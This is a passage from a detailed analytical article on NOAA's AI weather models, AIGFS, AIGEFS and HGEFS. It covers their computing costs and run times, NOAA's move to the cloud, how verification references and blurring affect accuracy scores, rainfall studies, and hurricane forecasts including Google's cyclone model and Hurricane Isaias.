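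Whether to count assimilation depends on the decision being made. While NOAA runs GFS, it has to produce the analyses anyway, so adding AIGFS requires only the extra 0.3% in computing. If NOAA switched off the 16-day GFS forecast, it would save that forecast's computing but would still have to produce the analyses. The same is true of AIGEFS, which NOAA starts from GEFS's initial states.

### A shorter run and an earlier forecast

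NOAA said in its launch announcement that the shorter run gets data to forecasters sooner than GFS does. The time saved depends on how far ahead they are looking. If both models start at the same moment, advance at a steady pace and release each part of the forecast as they finish it, a 40-minute run covers a day of weather every 2.5 minutes, while a 160-minute run takes 10 minutes per day of weather.

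| End of forecast day | AIGFS ready after | GFS ready after | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 | 12.5 minutes | 50 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| 10 | 25 minutes | 100 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 16 | 40 minutes | 160 minutes | 120 minutes |

Estimated from the run times, a forecast for tomorrow's storms would arrive only a few minutes sooner, while one for two weeks ahead would arrive nearly two hours sooner, though the people using it probably have less need for the extra time. Comparing when the two models' files reach users would give better evidence.

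Running the network takes up only a small part of the wait for an AIGFS forecast. LuckGrib had the 12:00 UTC run of 20 August 2026 ready at 16:32 UTC, four hours and 32 minutes after its nominal start. The network accounts for about 40 minutes of that and LuckGrib's own processing for 10 minutes or less, which leaves roughly three hours and 40 minutes for everything else.

If NOAA had cut the run to four minutes, that forecast would have been ready at about 15:56. HGEFS users would have gained nothing, because they have to wait for GEFS anyway.

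### Moving to the cloud

NOAA plans to move its operational models from its own supercomputers to Google Cloud. *NOAA Migrates Weather Supercomputing System to Google Cloud* (Smith, 2026) reported the plan on 28 July 2026, the day after NOAA upgraded AIGFS. NOAA says it will first set up the computing in the cloud, then transfer the models one by one. It expects to move operations, including GFS and GEFS, through early 2027 and to finish by December 2027. *NOAA wants better forecasts* (Robles, 2026) reported on 26 October that the agency was still working out how to make the transition.

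NOAA says the cloud will give it the latest chips and extra capacity on demand, for example in tropical storm season. Access to GPUs could cut an AIGFS run from 40 minutes to four or less and make fine-tuning easier, since a shortage of GPU nodes delayed the first attempt. But NOAA would depend on Google for its main computing as well as for the network design behind its AI models.

The announcement also promises that new AI tools will cut the time to generate a global forecast "from hours to mere seconds". That seems possible for the calculation itself, since Tabas and colleagues cite under a minute for a ten-day GraphCast forecast on a single chip. But AIGFS has already cut the time from hours to 40 minutes, and users would still have to wait for the analysis.

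Physics-based models could get faster too. ICAMS, a US interagency body for weather services, reports that early tests of Earth system models ran about six times faster on modern GPU nodes than on modern CPU nodes, and did about 3.5 times as much work per watt. To get that speed, developers have to adapt or rewrite large amounts of code. If GFS needed one-sixth as much computing and AIGFS stayed on CPUs, AIGFS would use 1.8% as much computing as GFS, up from 0.3%. AIGFS would probably gain at least as much from GPUs, though, so the ratio might hardly change.

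Using the cloud could also affect whether reducing computing saves money. On a supercomputer of fixed size, a forecast that needs less computing frees nodes for other jobs but doesn't by itself lower the bill. If NOAA pays Google only for the computing it uses, cutting a GFS or GEFS run would save money directly, but if it pays for a fixed amount of capacity, the cut would mainly free capacity for other jobs, as it does now. NOAA's announcement doesn't describe the pricing.

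## Accuracy for large-scale and everyday weather

In its launch announcement, NOAA said AIGFS forecasts many large-scale weather features better than GFS. Most of the published evidence comes from NOAA's own developers, and the most detailed evidence predates the launch. Tabas and colleagues compared the global RMSE of AIGFS's experimental predecessor with that of GFS, using 2023 forecasts out to ten days.

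### Scores by variable and lead time

The table gives the approximate lead time beyond which the fine-tuned version, the likely basis of AIGFS version 1.0, was more accurate than GFS.

| Quantity | Scored against GDAS | Scored against ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500 hPa level | 2 days | 2 days |
| Wind at 200 hPa and at 10 m | 2 days | 2 days |
| Specific humidity at 700 hPa | 2 days | 2 days |
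| Rainfall over six hours | 2 days | 2 days |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 4–5 days | 1 day |
| Temperature at 2 m | 4–5 days | 1 day |
| Sea-level pressure | 4–5 days | 1 day |

Maps of the 500 hPa level show the ridges and troughs that steer storms. By day 10, the network's error in the height of this level was about 10% smaller than the GFS's. Results for North America, the tropics and each hemisphere were similar to the global ones.

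The retrained version's short-range advantage was evident in 2-metre temperature. Its anomaly correlation was about the same as GFS's on day 1 and higher afterwards, while the fine-tuned version's was noticeably lower than GFS's.

Tabas and colleagues also checked a month of live forecasts, from 11 September to 11 October 2024, level by level. At longer lead times, both versions had smaller errors than GFS through most of the lower atmosphere. The biggest gain was in the northern hemisphere between 300 and 200 hPa, roughly 9 to 12 km up, where the fine-tuned version cut the error in the height of these levels by more than 9.6 metres. Below the 850 hPa level, about 1.5 km up, errors in northern-hemisphere temperature and southern-hemisphere pressure-level height were larger than those of GFS at every lead time.

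### When the reference favours one model

Neither reference is neutral. For the same forecasts of 2-metre temperature, changing the reference moved the crossover from day 4 or 5 to day 1.

Scoring forecasts against GDAS analyses favours GFS at short range because each analysis starts from a short forecast by the same physics-based model. Suppose the air over a remote stretch of ocean is 17 °C, GFS forecasts 20 °C, and a neural network forecasts 18.5 °C. Observations there are so sparse that the assimilation corrects only a tenth of the GFS error, giving an analysis of 19.7 °C. Scored against that analysis, GFS is off by 0.3 °C and the network by 1.2 °C, although the network was twice as close to the true temperature. The effect is strongest in the first day or so, which is also when the network did worst against GFS, so some of that early deficit may not be real.

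ERA5 has the opposite problem, because the network had learned ERA5's systematic errors along with the weather. Tabas and colleagues also appear to have scored GFS only against GDAS, so the ERA5 column compares two models scored against different references. Google Research's *FAQ* for WeatherBench 2, the benchmark whose methods Tabas and colleagues used, lists scoring physics-based models against their own analyses as an improvement on the first version. This avoids penalising a model for differences between centres, but it also hides any error that a model shares with its own analysis.

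Rainfall forecasts are even harder to verify. An analysis contains no six-hour rainfall totals, so the "truth" for rain in the 2023 test presumably came from short forecasts, which can be badly wrong.

### How much of the gain could come from blurring

The squared-error formula from Subich and colleagues gives an idea of how much blurring can improve a model's RMSE. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the forecast and the real weather, weakening a full-strength forecast to the best strength gives

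$$\frac{\text{RMSE of weakened forecast}}{\text{RMSE of full-strength forecast}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{2-2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the ratio is 0.89, so blurring lowers the error by 11% without predicting the location of weather systems any more accurately. Forecasts of the 500 hPa height usually fall to about that correlation before day 10, so blurring alone could account for a 10% gain on day 10.

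Blurring probably doesn't account for all of the improvement, because anomaly correlation also improved at longer lead times, and weakening every anomaly equally leaves that score unchanged. But real blurring weakens small patterns more than large ones, which can also raise the anomaly correlation. Suppose large weather patterns make up 80% of the variance and small ones 20%, and a forecast has a correlation of 0.7 for the large patterns and zero for the small ones. Its overall correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the forecast leaves out the small patterns altogether, the correlation rises to $0.56/\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.63$, which is above the usual 0.6 threshold for a useful forecast.

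The 500 hPa height field has little fine detail for smoothing to remove, so a gain in its anomaly correlation is among the better signs of real skill. Smoothing more easily improves scores for humidity, near-surface wind and especially rain.

### What the operational results add

The National Weather Service opened its verification websites for AIGFS and the two ensembles on 17 June 2026. NCEP produces the AIGFS plots with the same verification system it uses for its other models. *Development of Operational Verification Capability* (Shi, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIGFS version 1.0 had a significantly higher anomaly correlation than GFS version 16 for the height of pressure levels, and a smaller bias in 2-metre temperature over the contiguous United States.

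The first result supports the 2023 test with forecasts from the operational model. "Significantly" means that the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, whatever its size. The summary gives neither the size nor the lead times, which matter because the predecessor did worse than GFS at short lead times. The forecasts were presumably compared with NOAA's own analysis, which should favour GFS at short range, so a gain there would be more convincing.

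The temperature result concerns only bias, the average error when warm and cold errors are allowed to cancel. A forecast that is 3 °C too warm on Monday and 3 °C too cold on Tuesday has no bias over the two days. A smaller bias would help someone estimating a season's total heating demand, but it doesn't guarantee a better forecast for tomorrow.

Wang and colleagues claimed more broadly before launch that AIGFS generally improves on the skill of GFS, but they cited the 2023 test for details, so their claim is not separate evidence.

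All these scores also average over many ordinary days. For example, two models might forecast a town's temperature for 100 days. Model A is off by 1 °C on 99 of them and by 8 °C on the other, during a cold snap. Model B is off by 1.2 °C and 4 °C on the same days. The average error is 1.07 °C for A and 1.23 °C for B, so A looks 13% better, although B would have been much more useful during the cold snap. Averages over a year of global forecasts or over the whole United States can hide such failures completely.

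Brocker et al. (2026) ask how much established ways of checking forecasts need to change for AI models. NOAA has a similar concern, and Shi and colleagues plan to develop new measures with the Developmental Testbed Center, which tests weather models for research and operations.

### Rain

Tabas and colleagues compared regional rainfall averages with observations during the 2024 test month. In one-day forecasts, both AI versions predicted about as much rain as GFS over the United States, East Asia and parts of the tropics, though the fine-tuned version tended to be the driest of the three. In five-day forecasts, the AI versions were generally closer than GFS to the observed averages for the tropics and the globe. A forecast can match a regional average even if it puts the rain in the wrong places within the region.

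*Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of where rain falls during atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring much of the heavy rain and snow to places such as western North America. The researchers, at the University of Oklahoma and the AI weather company Brightband, found 3,564 of these events between April 2021 and December 2024. They compared satellite rainfall estimates with 24-hour forecasts from GFS, the average of the GEFS ensemble, GraphCast and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). GraphCast started from European analyses, so the test covers the network design behind AIGFS but not NOAA's training or starting data.

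One of their scores, the critical success index, divides the number of correctly forecast heavy-rain cells by the number of cells where heavy rain was forecast, observed or both. If heavy rain was forecast in ten cells and observed in ten, but only five overlapped, the score would be 5/15, or 0.33. The fractions skill score compares the share of heavy-rain cells within blocks of 15 by 15 cells, about 400 km across at the equator, so a small displacement lowers it less.

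| | GraphCast and AIFS | GFS and GEFS average |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of rainfall, day 1 | above 0.70 | below about 0.13 |
| Correlation of rainfall, day 10 | 0.27–0.29 | below about 0.13 |
| Fractions skill score for heavy rain, day 1 | about 0.61 | 0.22–0.24 |

The AI models were much less reliable on amounts. They produced moderate to heavy rain too often, and at short range they predicted too much rain where the heaviest rain fell. That excess shrank to zero around days 7 and 8 and became a shortfall by day 10, so the zero bias at day 7 is not evidence of better forecasts. GFS was too dry overall, but on day 1 its mix of light and heavy amounts closely matched the satellite estimates.

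The gap in the table is suspiciously large. If the table is right, GFS places tomorrow's rain less well than GraphCast places rain ten days ahead. That is hard to reconcile with the similar day-1 rainfall in NOAA's test, or with Vicens-Miquel and colleagues' own example from July 2023, in which all four models got the broad orientation of a rain band right at short range. Blurring can't explain the gap, because the GEFS average is also smooth and scored as badly as GFS. The GFS and GEFS files came from NOAA's archive, while the GraphCast and AIFS files came from a different one. A mistake in timing or adding up the NOAA rainfall could have lowered the scores of both NOAA models, though this is only a guess. The size of the AI advantage needs checking before anyone relies on it.

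Two choices in the test also affect the results. Each forecast cell covers several satellite cells, and the researchers used the wettest of them as the truth. This makes every model look drier than a comparison with the cell average would, so the AI models' true excess may be larger than reported. The researchers also picked only cases in which an atmospheric river occurred. This keeps important events from being averaged out, but the test doesn't penalize models for predicting rain from atmospheric rivers that never form.

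### Scores at weather stations

Comparing forecasts with station readings can avoid the bias in the analyses, although some of the same readings also go into the analyses. NOAA's site includes an NCEP page comparing AIGFS 2-metre temperatures with observations. The smaller US bias that Shi and colleagues report probably comes from comparisons of this kind. This finding is the only published AIGFS result against stations that NOAA has summarised in words, and the summary gives no figure.

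The evidence on AIFS suggests some caution. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared it with ECMWF's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) at stations around the world. Before any statistical correction, IFS had significantly better CRPS at more stations than AIFS did, in all three regions studied and at every lead time.

Correcting the IFS and AIFS forecasts with past station readings narrowed the gap between them. With one correction method, the difference on day 1 was significant at only 25% of stations, and IFS was better at 71% of those. In the tropics, the corrected AIFS forecasts were better at every lead time.

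Part of IFS's advantage may come from its finer grid. If the average ground height in a 28-km cell is 300 metres above a valley station, a perfect forecast for the cell will be about 2 °C too cold for the station, assuming air cools by 6.5 °C per kilometre of height. AIGFS has the same disadvantage against the 13-km GFS. This error would matter less to a utility that already corrects its forecasts for each station than to someone who reads temperatures directly off the map.

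### AIFS version 2 and WeatherNext 3

ECMWF upgraded the single-forecast version of AIFS along with the ensemble in May 2026. Google followed on 3 September with WeatherNext 3, which Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced for use in products such as Search and Maps. Both systems forecast more kinds of everyday weather than AIGFS does:

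| | AIGFS | AIFS ensemble, version 2 | WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per run | 1 | 51 | 64 |
| Grid spacing near the surface | 28 km | 31 km | 11 km |
| Time between outputs | 6 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour near the surface |
| Cloud cover | no | yes | yes |
| Humidity at 2 m | no | yes, as dew point | yes, as dew point |
| Trained directly on station readings | no | no | yes |

According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS has an advantage over IFS of up to one day of lead time in forecasting rainfall. That evaluation predates AIFS version 2, for which ECMWF has published scorecards covering January to March 2026.

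Google's evidence also comes from its own developers. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the live system with version 2 of the AIFS ensemble from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Google had stopped training on 30 June, so the test weather was new to the network. WeatherNext 3's CRPS for upper-air variables was about 10% lower than the AIFS ensemble's over the first week of the forecast. It also forecast temperature and humidity substantially better at airport weather stations excluded from training, and its wind-speed score there was about 5% better.

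Rasp and colleagues scored each system's upper-air forecasts against its own starting analysis. They scored surface fields against 11-km data, which favours the model with the finer grid, and they acknowledge that this explains some of the difference. The station results are stronger evidence because they compare both systems with the same readings, though six weeks of summer data provide little evidence about winter.

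A separate test of 2024 forecasts shows how much a reference can matter. Compared with Google's previous model and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, WeatherNext 3 improved the CRPS for rain at short lead times by these amounts:

| Reference for rainfall | Largest improvement |
|---|---|
| Satellite estimates | 60% |
| US radar, adjusted with rain gauges | 30% |
| Rain gauges | 10% |

WeatherNext 3 had trained on the same kind of satellite estimates, so the 60% figure is the least trustworthy of the three. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the gauge test used 24-hour totals instead of six-hour ones and the radar covers only the contiguous United States. Still, the 10% figure is the most relevant for a buyer interested in rain on the ground. Rasp and colleagues also stopped their scoring by rainfall rate at 4 mm in six hours, well short of a flood, because heavier rain was too rare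 to score reliably.

Blurring affects these ensemble scores less than it affects the RMSE of a single forecast. But training scored each place separately, and individual WeatherNext 3 forecasts contain faint hexagonal patterns from the network's mesh, most visibly in rain.

Rasp and colleagues did not include AIGFS in their comparison, and its rank can't be inferred from the percentages because NOAA measured its gains over GFS in different years and with different scores. A single forecast would also be at a disadvantage against an ensemble on CRPS, so it would be fairer to compare AIGFS with the single-forecast version of AIFS.

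The study of atmospheric rivers comes closest to a shared test. AIFS was only slightly ahead of GraphCast on several measures when both started from European analyses, which suggests that GraphCast's older network design isn't a great weakness for that kind of rain. The study doesn't show how starting from GDAS affects AIGFS. Daily GraphCast runs from European analyses could have helped answer that, but ECMWF stopped running the model when it upgraded AIFS.

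A proper ranking would need forecasts from all three systems for the same dates, scored against the same stations. Such a comparison could appear in Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, which scores AI and physics-based models every day.

### Whether version 1.1 changed the scores

The National Weather Service and NOAA's developers report that version 1.1 of AIGFS improved forecasts, including for rain, but give no figures. The results from Shi and colleagues are for version 1.0, and the outside tests described above don't cover either version. So the scores may well have improved, but nobody has yet published by how much.

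If version 1.1 only restored the missing detail, its RMSE should get worse, by up to about 12% at a correlation of 0.6. An unchanged RMSE with realistic detail would therefore be an improvement, and a lower RMSE would be a larger one. The extra training on GDAS complicates this comparison, because it should improve scores against GDAS partly by training the network to reproduce GDAS's errors. Comparing the forecasts with rain gauges and station temperatures would show more clearly whether they had improved.

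The dates on NOAA's plots also matter, because an average that spans the 27 July 2026 upgrade mixes the versions before and after it. The baseline may soon change too, as the National Weather Service has proposed replacing version 16 of GFS with version 17. A lead over version 16 may not hold against version 17.

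## Hurricane track and intensity forecasts

A hurricane covers too little of the globe to change a global score much, so forecasters judge hurricane forecasts separately. They score the track, meaning where the storm's centre goes, and the intensity, meaning how strong its winds get. (Hurricanes and typhoons are regional names for strong tropical cyclones.)

### Why a good track can come with a weak storm

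Winds over a region thousands of kilometres wide steer a hurricane. A quarter-degree grid represents these winds well, and AIGFS's predecessor forecast large-scale winds better than GFS after the first two days, so it makes sense that AIGFS would also improve track forecasts at longer lead times.

Intensity depends on a much smaller area. The strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of thunderstorms around the calm eye, often only 20 or 30 km from the centre. Suppose the wind peaks at 120 knots (222 km/h) 20 km from the centre. Inside that radius it falls steadily to zero, and outside it weakens with the square root of distance. Its average across a 28-km grid cell centred on the peak is

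$$\frac{1}{28}\left(\int_{6}^{20} 120\,\frac{r}{20}\,dr + \int_{20}^{34} 120\sqrt{\frac{20}{r}}\,dr\right) \approx 91\ \text{knots}$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre in kilometres. The averaging alone turns a Category 4 hurricane into a Category 2 on the five-step US scale. Real models lose more, because they can't properly represent a feature only one cell wide, and training on squared error blurs the storm further.

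Track and intensity errors are related, since a misplaced storm passes over different water and through different winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared the two errors for individual ensemble members, using 106 storms from 2021–2023 and 41 from 2025. Members that put a storm farther from its real position also tended to have larger intensity errors. But the correlation was only moderate, and members with similar track errors had very different intensity errors.

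### How the National Hurricane Center measures errors

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of the National Weather Service, issues the official US hurricane forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. After each season it compares them with the "best track", its own reconstruction of each storm's positions and winds.

Track error is the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position:

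$$d = 2R\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_f-\varphi_o}{2} + \cos\varphi_f\cos\varphi_o\sin^2\frac{\lambda_f-\lambda_o}{2}}$$

Here $\varphi$ is latitude, $\lambda$ is longitude, $R$ is the Earth's radius, and the subscripts mark the forecast and observed positions. Intensity error is $|V_f - V_o|$, where $V$ is the highest one-minute average wind speed near the surface.

Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, so NHC also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is lower than a simple baseline's. For tracks, the baseline uses only the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives an average five-day track error of 671 km for GFS in the 2025 Atlantic season, against 794 km for the baseline. This is a skill of about 15%, which is very low for a modern model.

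Measuring track error as a single distance can hide whether a forecast got the storm's timing or its path wrong. If a storm is moving north at 30 km/h, a forecast that brings it ashore three hours early has an error of 90 km, the same as one that puts the landfall 90 km to the east or west, in a different town. Forecasters therefore split the error into an along-track part, which is mostly about timing, and a cross-track part. WPLG Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reports that Google's model had the lowest overall error but missed the timing of the storm's turn out to sea.

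### What NOAA has reported about its own models

In its launch announcement, carried by Ocean News, NOAA said AIGFS version 1.0 significantly improved longer-range track forecasts but had worse intensity forecasts. It gave no error figures or number of storms for either result. NHC's tables for 2025 don't include AIGFS, although its forecasters had NOAA's AI models available to evaluate that season.

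Both results fit what other developers have found. DeMaria (2024) applied NHC's verification procedure to early AI models, including GraphCast, which forecast tracks well but made winds much too weak. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, fine-tuning on forecasts of several successive steps clearly improved track forecasts but seriously degraded intensity forecasts. AIGFS version 1.0 was probably fine-tuned this way, on forecasts of 12 to 14 steps. Longer training forecasts also increase blurring, so this one training choice may explain both of NOAA's results.

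The significance of the improvement in track forecasts depends on which seasons NOAA used. GFS's five-day track forecasts were poor in the Atlantic in 2025, so beating them is less impressive if the comparison included that season.

Michaud announced that version 1.1, which has a new loss function and extra training, forecasts intensity better, but again gave no figures. No scores for it from the 2026 season have been published. NHC published its report on the 2025 season on 30 March 2026, so its report on 2026 is probably still months away.

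The best evidence that the new loss should help comes from Subich and colleagues. In forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022, their version of GraphCast produced stronger storms than the version trained with the original loss, and predicted their positions equally well. Five days ahead, both versions predicted Hurricane Ian's position to within about 125 km, but the original version made the storm unrealistically weak.

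However, the European analyses used as the training target also made storms too weak, and GDAS analyses on the same 28-km grid should have a similar problem. If a hurricane has 120-knot winds and the analysis has 90, a network that reproduces the analysis perfectly will be 30 knots too low, and better training on GDAS can't remove that part of the error.

*AIFS-TC* (2026) reports that across 70 storms in 2025, ECMWF's AI model AIFS had an average intensity error of 28.9 knots and an average bias of −28.8 knots, so nearly all of the error came from forecasts that were too weak. Such a one-sided error is easier to correct, and a simple statistical correction reduced it to 10.8 knots, close to the 10.2 knots of Google's cyclone model.

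AIGFS might benefit from a similar correction, but these figures don't show how weak its storms are, because version 1.1 uses a different loss. According to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), ECMWF introduced its correction in August 2026 for its single AI forecast only and was still testing it on the ensemble.

NOAA also listed hurricane intensity as the area where HGEFS needs to improve. Pooling GEFS and AIGEFS members can't cancel a bias that both ensembles share. For example, if GEFS members are 15 knots too weak on average and AIGEFS members are 25 knots too weak, the HGEFS average is 20 knots too weak, which is worse than GEFS alone.

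The storm looks even weaker on maps of the ensemble average. Suppose four members each have a hurricane with 80-knot winds, but in different places. At each place, one member has 80 knots and the other three have, say, 30, so the average map peaks at only 42.5 knots. Forecasters avoid this by finding the storm in each member first and then averaging the peak winds. Users who receive only the average fields, as from NSF Unidata's feed, can't do that.

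### How Google's cyclone model handles intensity

NHC also consults WeatherNext Cyclones, a model outside NOAA's suite that Google developed with NHC and other weather agencies. Like AIGFS, it works with global weather data on a 28-km grid, but it also forecasts each storm's track, maximum wind and wind structure directly.

To make that possible, the developers trained one network on both nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and a historical database of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). The network therefore learns the maximum wind recorded for each storm, even if no grid cell contains a wind that strong. In the earlier example, it could associate the 91-knot storm in the coarse data with a real 120-knot storm. AIGFS's training data included no such storm records.

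A smaller version on a 111-km grid also performs well, which surprised researchers, and Google DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand why. One possible explanation is that a storm's surroundings and recent history contain much of the information needed to predict its strength. NHC has long used statistical models based on this idea, which estimate intensity from the large-scale conditions in a physics-based forecast. But the new network's forecasts are much more accurate than those from the statistical models, so this can't be the full explanation.

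The model makes an ensemble by feeding random inputs into the network. Each ensemble had 50 15-day forecasts in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger ensemble is meant to capture rare outcomes, such as a storm that strengthens very quickly. An outcome with a 1% chance would be missing from about 60% of 50-member ensembles, but should appear in around ten members of a 1,000-member ensemble.

In Google's tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) gives an average five-day track error of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

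On 6 August 2026 Google released the code and weights of the cyclone model and of WeatherNext 2, a later update. The licence is permissive, so NOAA could adapt the model as it adapted GraphCast. The release didn't include WeatherNext 3, which Google was running as an experimental ensemble for hurricanes by September.

### Google's model in the 2025 and 2026 seasons

The 2025 season is a stronger test than Google's own, because the model made its forecasts in real time, before anyone knew what the storms would do. These are the average track errors that Cangialosi and colleagues report, converted to kilometres:

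| Ocean and lead time | NHC official | Google | GFS | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 58 | 49 | 85 | 170 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 151 | 123 | 238 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 312 | 321 | 671 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 | 51 | 56 | 157 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 97 | 84 | 145 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 207 | 162 | 295 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, Google's error was 18% lower than that of the official NHC forecast at three days, and the two were about equal at five days. NHC calls Google's advantage in the Atlantic slight. In the eastern Pacific, Google's five-day error was 22% lower, even though NHC had one of its best seasons on record there.

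The intensity errors, in knots, are less one-sided:

| Ocean and lead time | NHC official | Google | GFS | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 174 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 25.8 | 104 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 32.2 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 7.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 157 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 10.5 | 12.9 | 17.1 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 14.2 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 49 |

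Google's model matched the official forecast in the Atlantic and did slightly worse in the Pacific. NOAA's high-resolution regional hurricane model, which solves the equations of physics, beat Google's model in the Pacific at five days, the longest range, with an intensity error of 12.0 knots. So fine grids still have some value for forecasting intensity.

Intensity was hard to forecast in the Atlantic season because of rapid intensification, an increase in maximum wind of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. This happened 23 times, and NHC's intensity errors at lead times of two and a half days or more were 40–50% above their five-year averages. Over 2023–2025, NHC's forecasters detected rapid intensification more often than the models in the comparison. Google's model was new in 2025, so the comparison probably provides little evidence about it.

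The Atlantic comparison leaves out the first two of 13 storms because Google's model was not yet available. Successive forecasts for one storm also tend to share the same error, so the 59 five-day forecasts amount to far fewer than 59 separate tests.

The table for GFS doesn't use its latest run, either. NHC issues each forecast three hours after its nominal start, so the noon forecast comes out at 15:00 UTC, but the noon GFS run doesn't finish until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore use the previous run, adjusted to match the storm's current position and strength. AIGFS takes less time to run but would have the same problem, because its noon files only start reaching NSF Unidata between 15:00 and 16:00 UTC.

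The only figures for 2026 are preliminary ones that James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled for storms up to 6 September. WPLG Local 10 reported that Google's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day track error was up to 30% lower than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's, and the most accurate came from a consensus that corrects several models for their past biases. The Atlantic had no hurricane until October, so these intensity results include no Atlantic hurricanes.

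The same figures show that Google's track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Kauaʻi in early September, were the most accurate overall but jumped back and forth from run to run. NHC, by contrast, moved its forecast steadily east. Average errors don't measure this inconsistency between runs. An emergency manager who has to order an evacuation may prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that doesn't reverse six hours later.

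Many of the people who evaluate the model have also worked on it. Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin co-wrote Google's paper. The evaluation formulas require little judgement, so this probably doesn't affect the numbers much, but a check by people outside the project would still be useful.

### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias crossed the Gulf coast in October 2026, over two months after AIGFS version 1.1 began running. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google's model predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. On 7 October NHC moved its forecast east, but it remained west of Google's.

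The models still disagreed the next morning. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), issued about 40 hours before landfall, reported that physics-based models forecast a track farther west than AI models did. NHC gave more weight to Google's ensemble average and the bias-corrected consensus, which had been its best track guidance that year.

The hurricane came ashore near Destin, Florida, at 8:30 p.m. local time on 9 October (01:30 UTC on 10 October). The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) gives maximum winds of 105 mph, about 91 knots, and a central pressure of 971 hPa.

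These records are enough to calculate the official forecast's track error at landfall. The forecast put Isaias at 28.4°N, 87.6°W at 18:00 UTC on 9 October and at 31.0°N, 87.6°W twelve hours later. A straight line between those positions gives 30.0°N, 87.6°W at the time of landfall. The storm made landfall at 30.4°N, 86.5°W, so the error was about 114 km, slightly more than NHC's 2025 Atlantic average of 99 km for two-day forecasts.

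Nearly all of that error was to the side of the storm's actual path. The forecast track crossed the Alabama coast roughly 105 km west of the actual landfall, but only about an hour late. The intensity forecast was excellent, at 90 knots for 18:00 UTC, a few hours before landfall. NHC's director told Meszaros that the official forecast also beat Google's model on intensity.

*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes the available record for NOAA's AI suite, an analysis of ensembles by the weather company HurriLab. The analysis includes AIGEFS but not AIGFS, which produces a single forecast rather than an ensemble. HurriLab used the fair energy score, which works like fair CRPS but uses distances between storm positions instead of differences in temperature.

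Google's versions scored best for track. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA came next, well ahead of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and GEFS. Both physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late. Three days ahead, Google's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours. Lowry gives no distances for AIGEFS and no comparison of its intensity forecasts, so Isaias doesn't show whether NOAA's models have overcome their main weakness.

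Lowry doesn't mention HGEFS. The average HGEFS position would have been halfway between those of AIGEFS and GEFS, so pooling the two probably gave a worse track forecast for this storm than AIGEFS alone. The wider range of positions might still have helped someone plan for the worst case.

Every forecast for Isaias depended on much the same large-scale pattern, with a ridge of high pressure building west from the Bahamas and a trough over Texas. A model that got this pattern right would have done well in run after run, so even dozens of good forecasts amount to little more than one successful test. Suppose one model is better than another and, in the long run, has the smaller error in 60% of storms. Over 11 storms, as many as in the 2025 Atlantic comparison, there is still about a 25% chance that the worse model has the smaller error more often.

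In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, who then held that post, warned against judging a tool by one storm. Hogsett named Hurricane Melissa in 2025 as a success for the AI models but said traditional models had done better in other cases. Hogsett later founded HurriLab and is another co-author of Google's paper.

Isaias does show, however, that two physics-based ensembles from separate centres can be wrong in the same direction. Their agreement would have given forecasters false confidence. AIGEFS starts from the same states as GEFS but did much better, which suggests that the starting data weren't the main cause of GEFS's error. The older ensembles' track errors for Isaias were more than double the five-year average, so AIGEFS's usual advantage over GEFS is probably smaller.

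## Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Isaias was no stronger than many of the hurricanes in the networks' training data. A heatwave or storm more extreme than any in those data is a harder test. A physics-based model uses the same equations at 45 °C as at 40 °C, but a neural network relies on patterns learned from examples, and those patterns may not hold in conditions more extreme than the examples.

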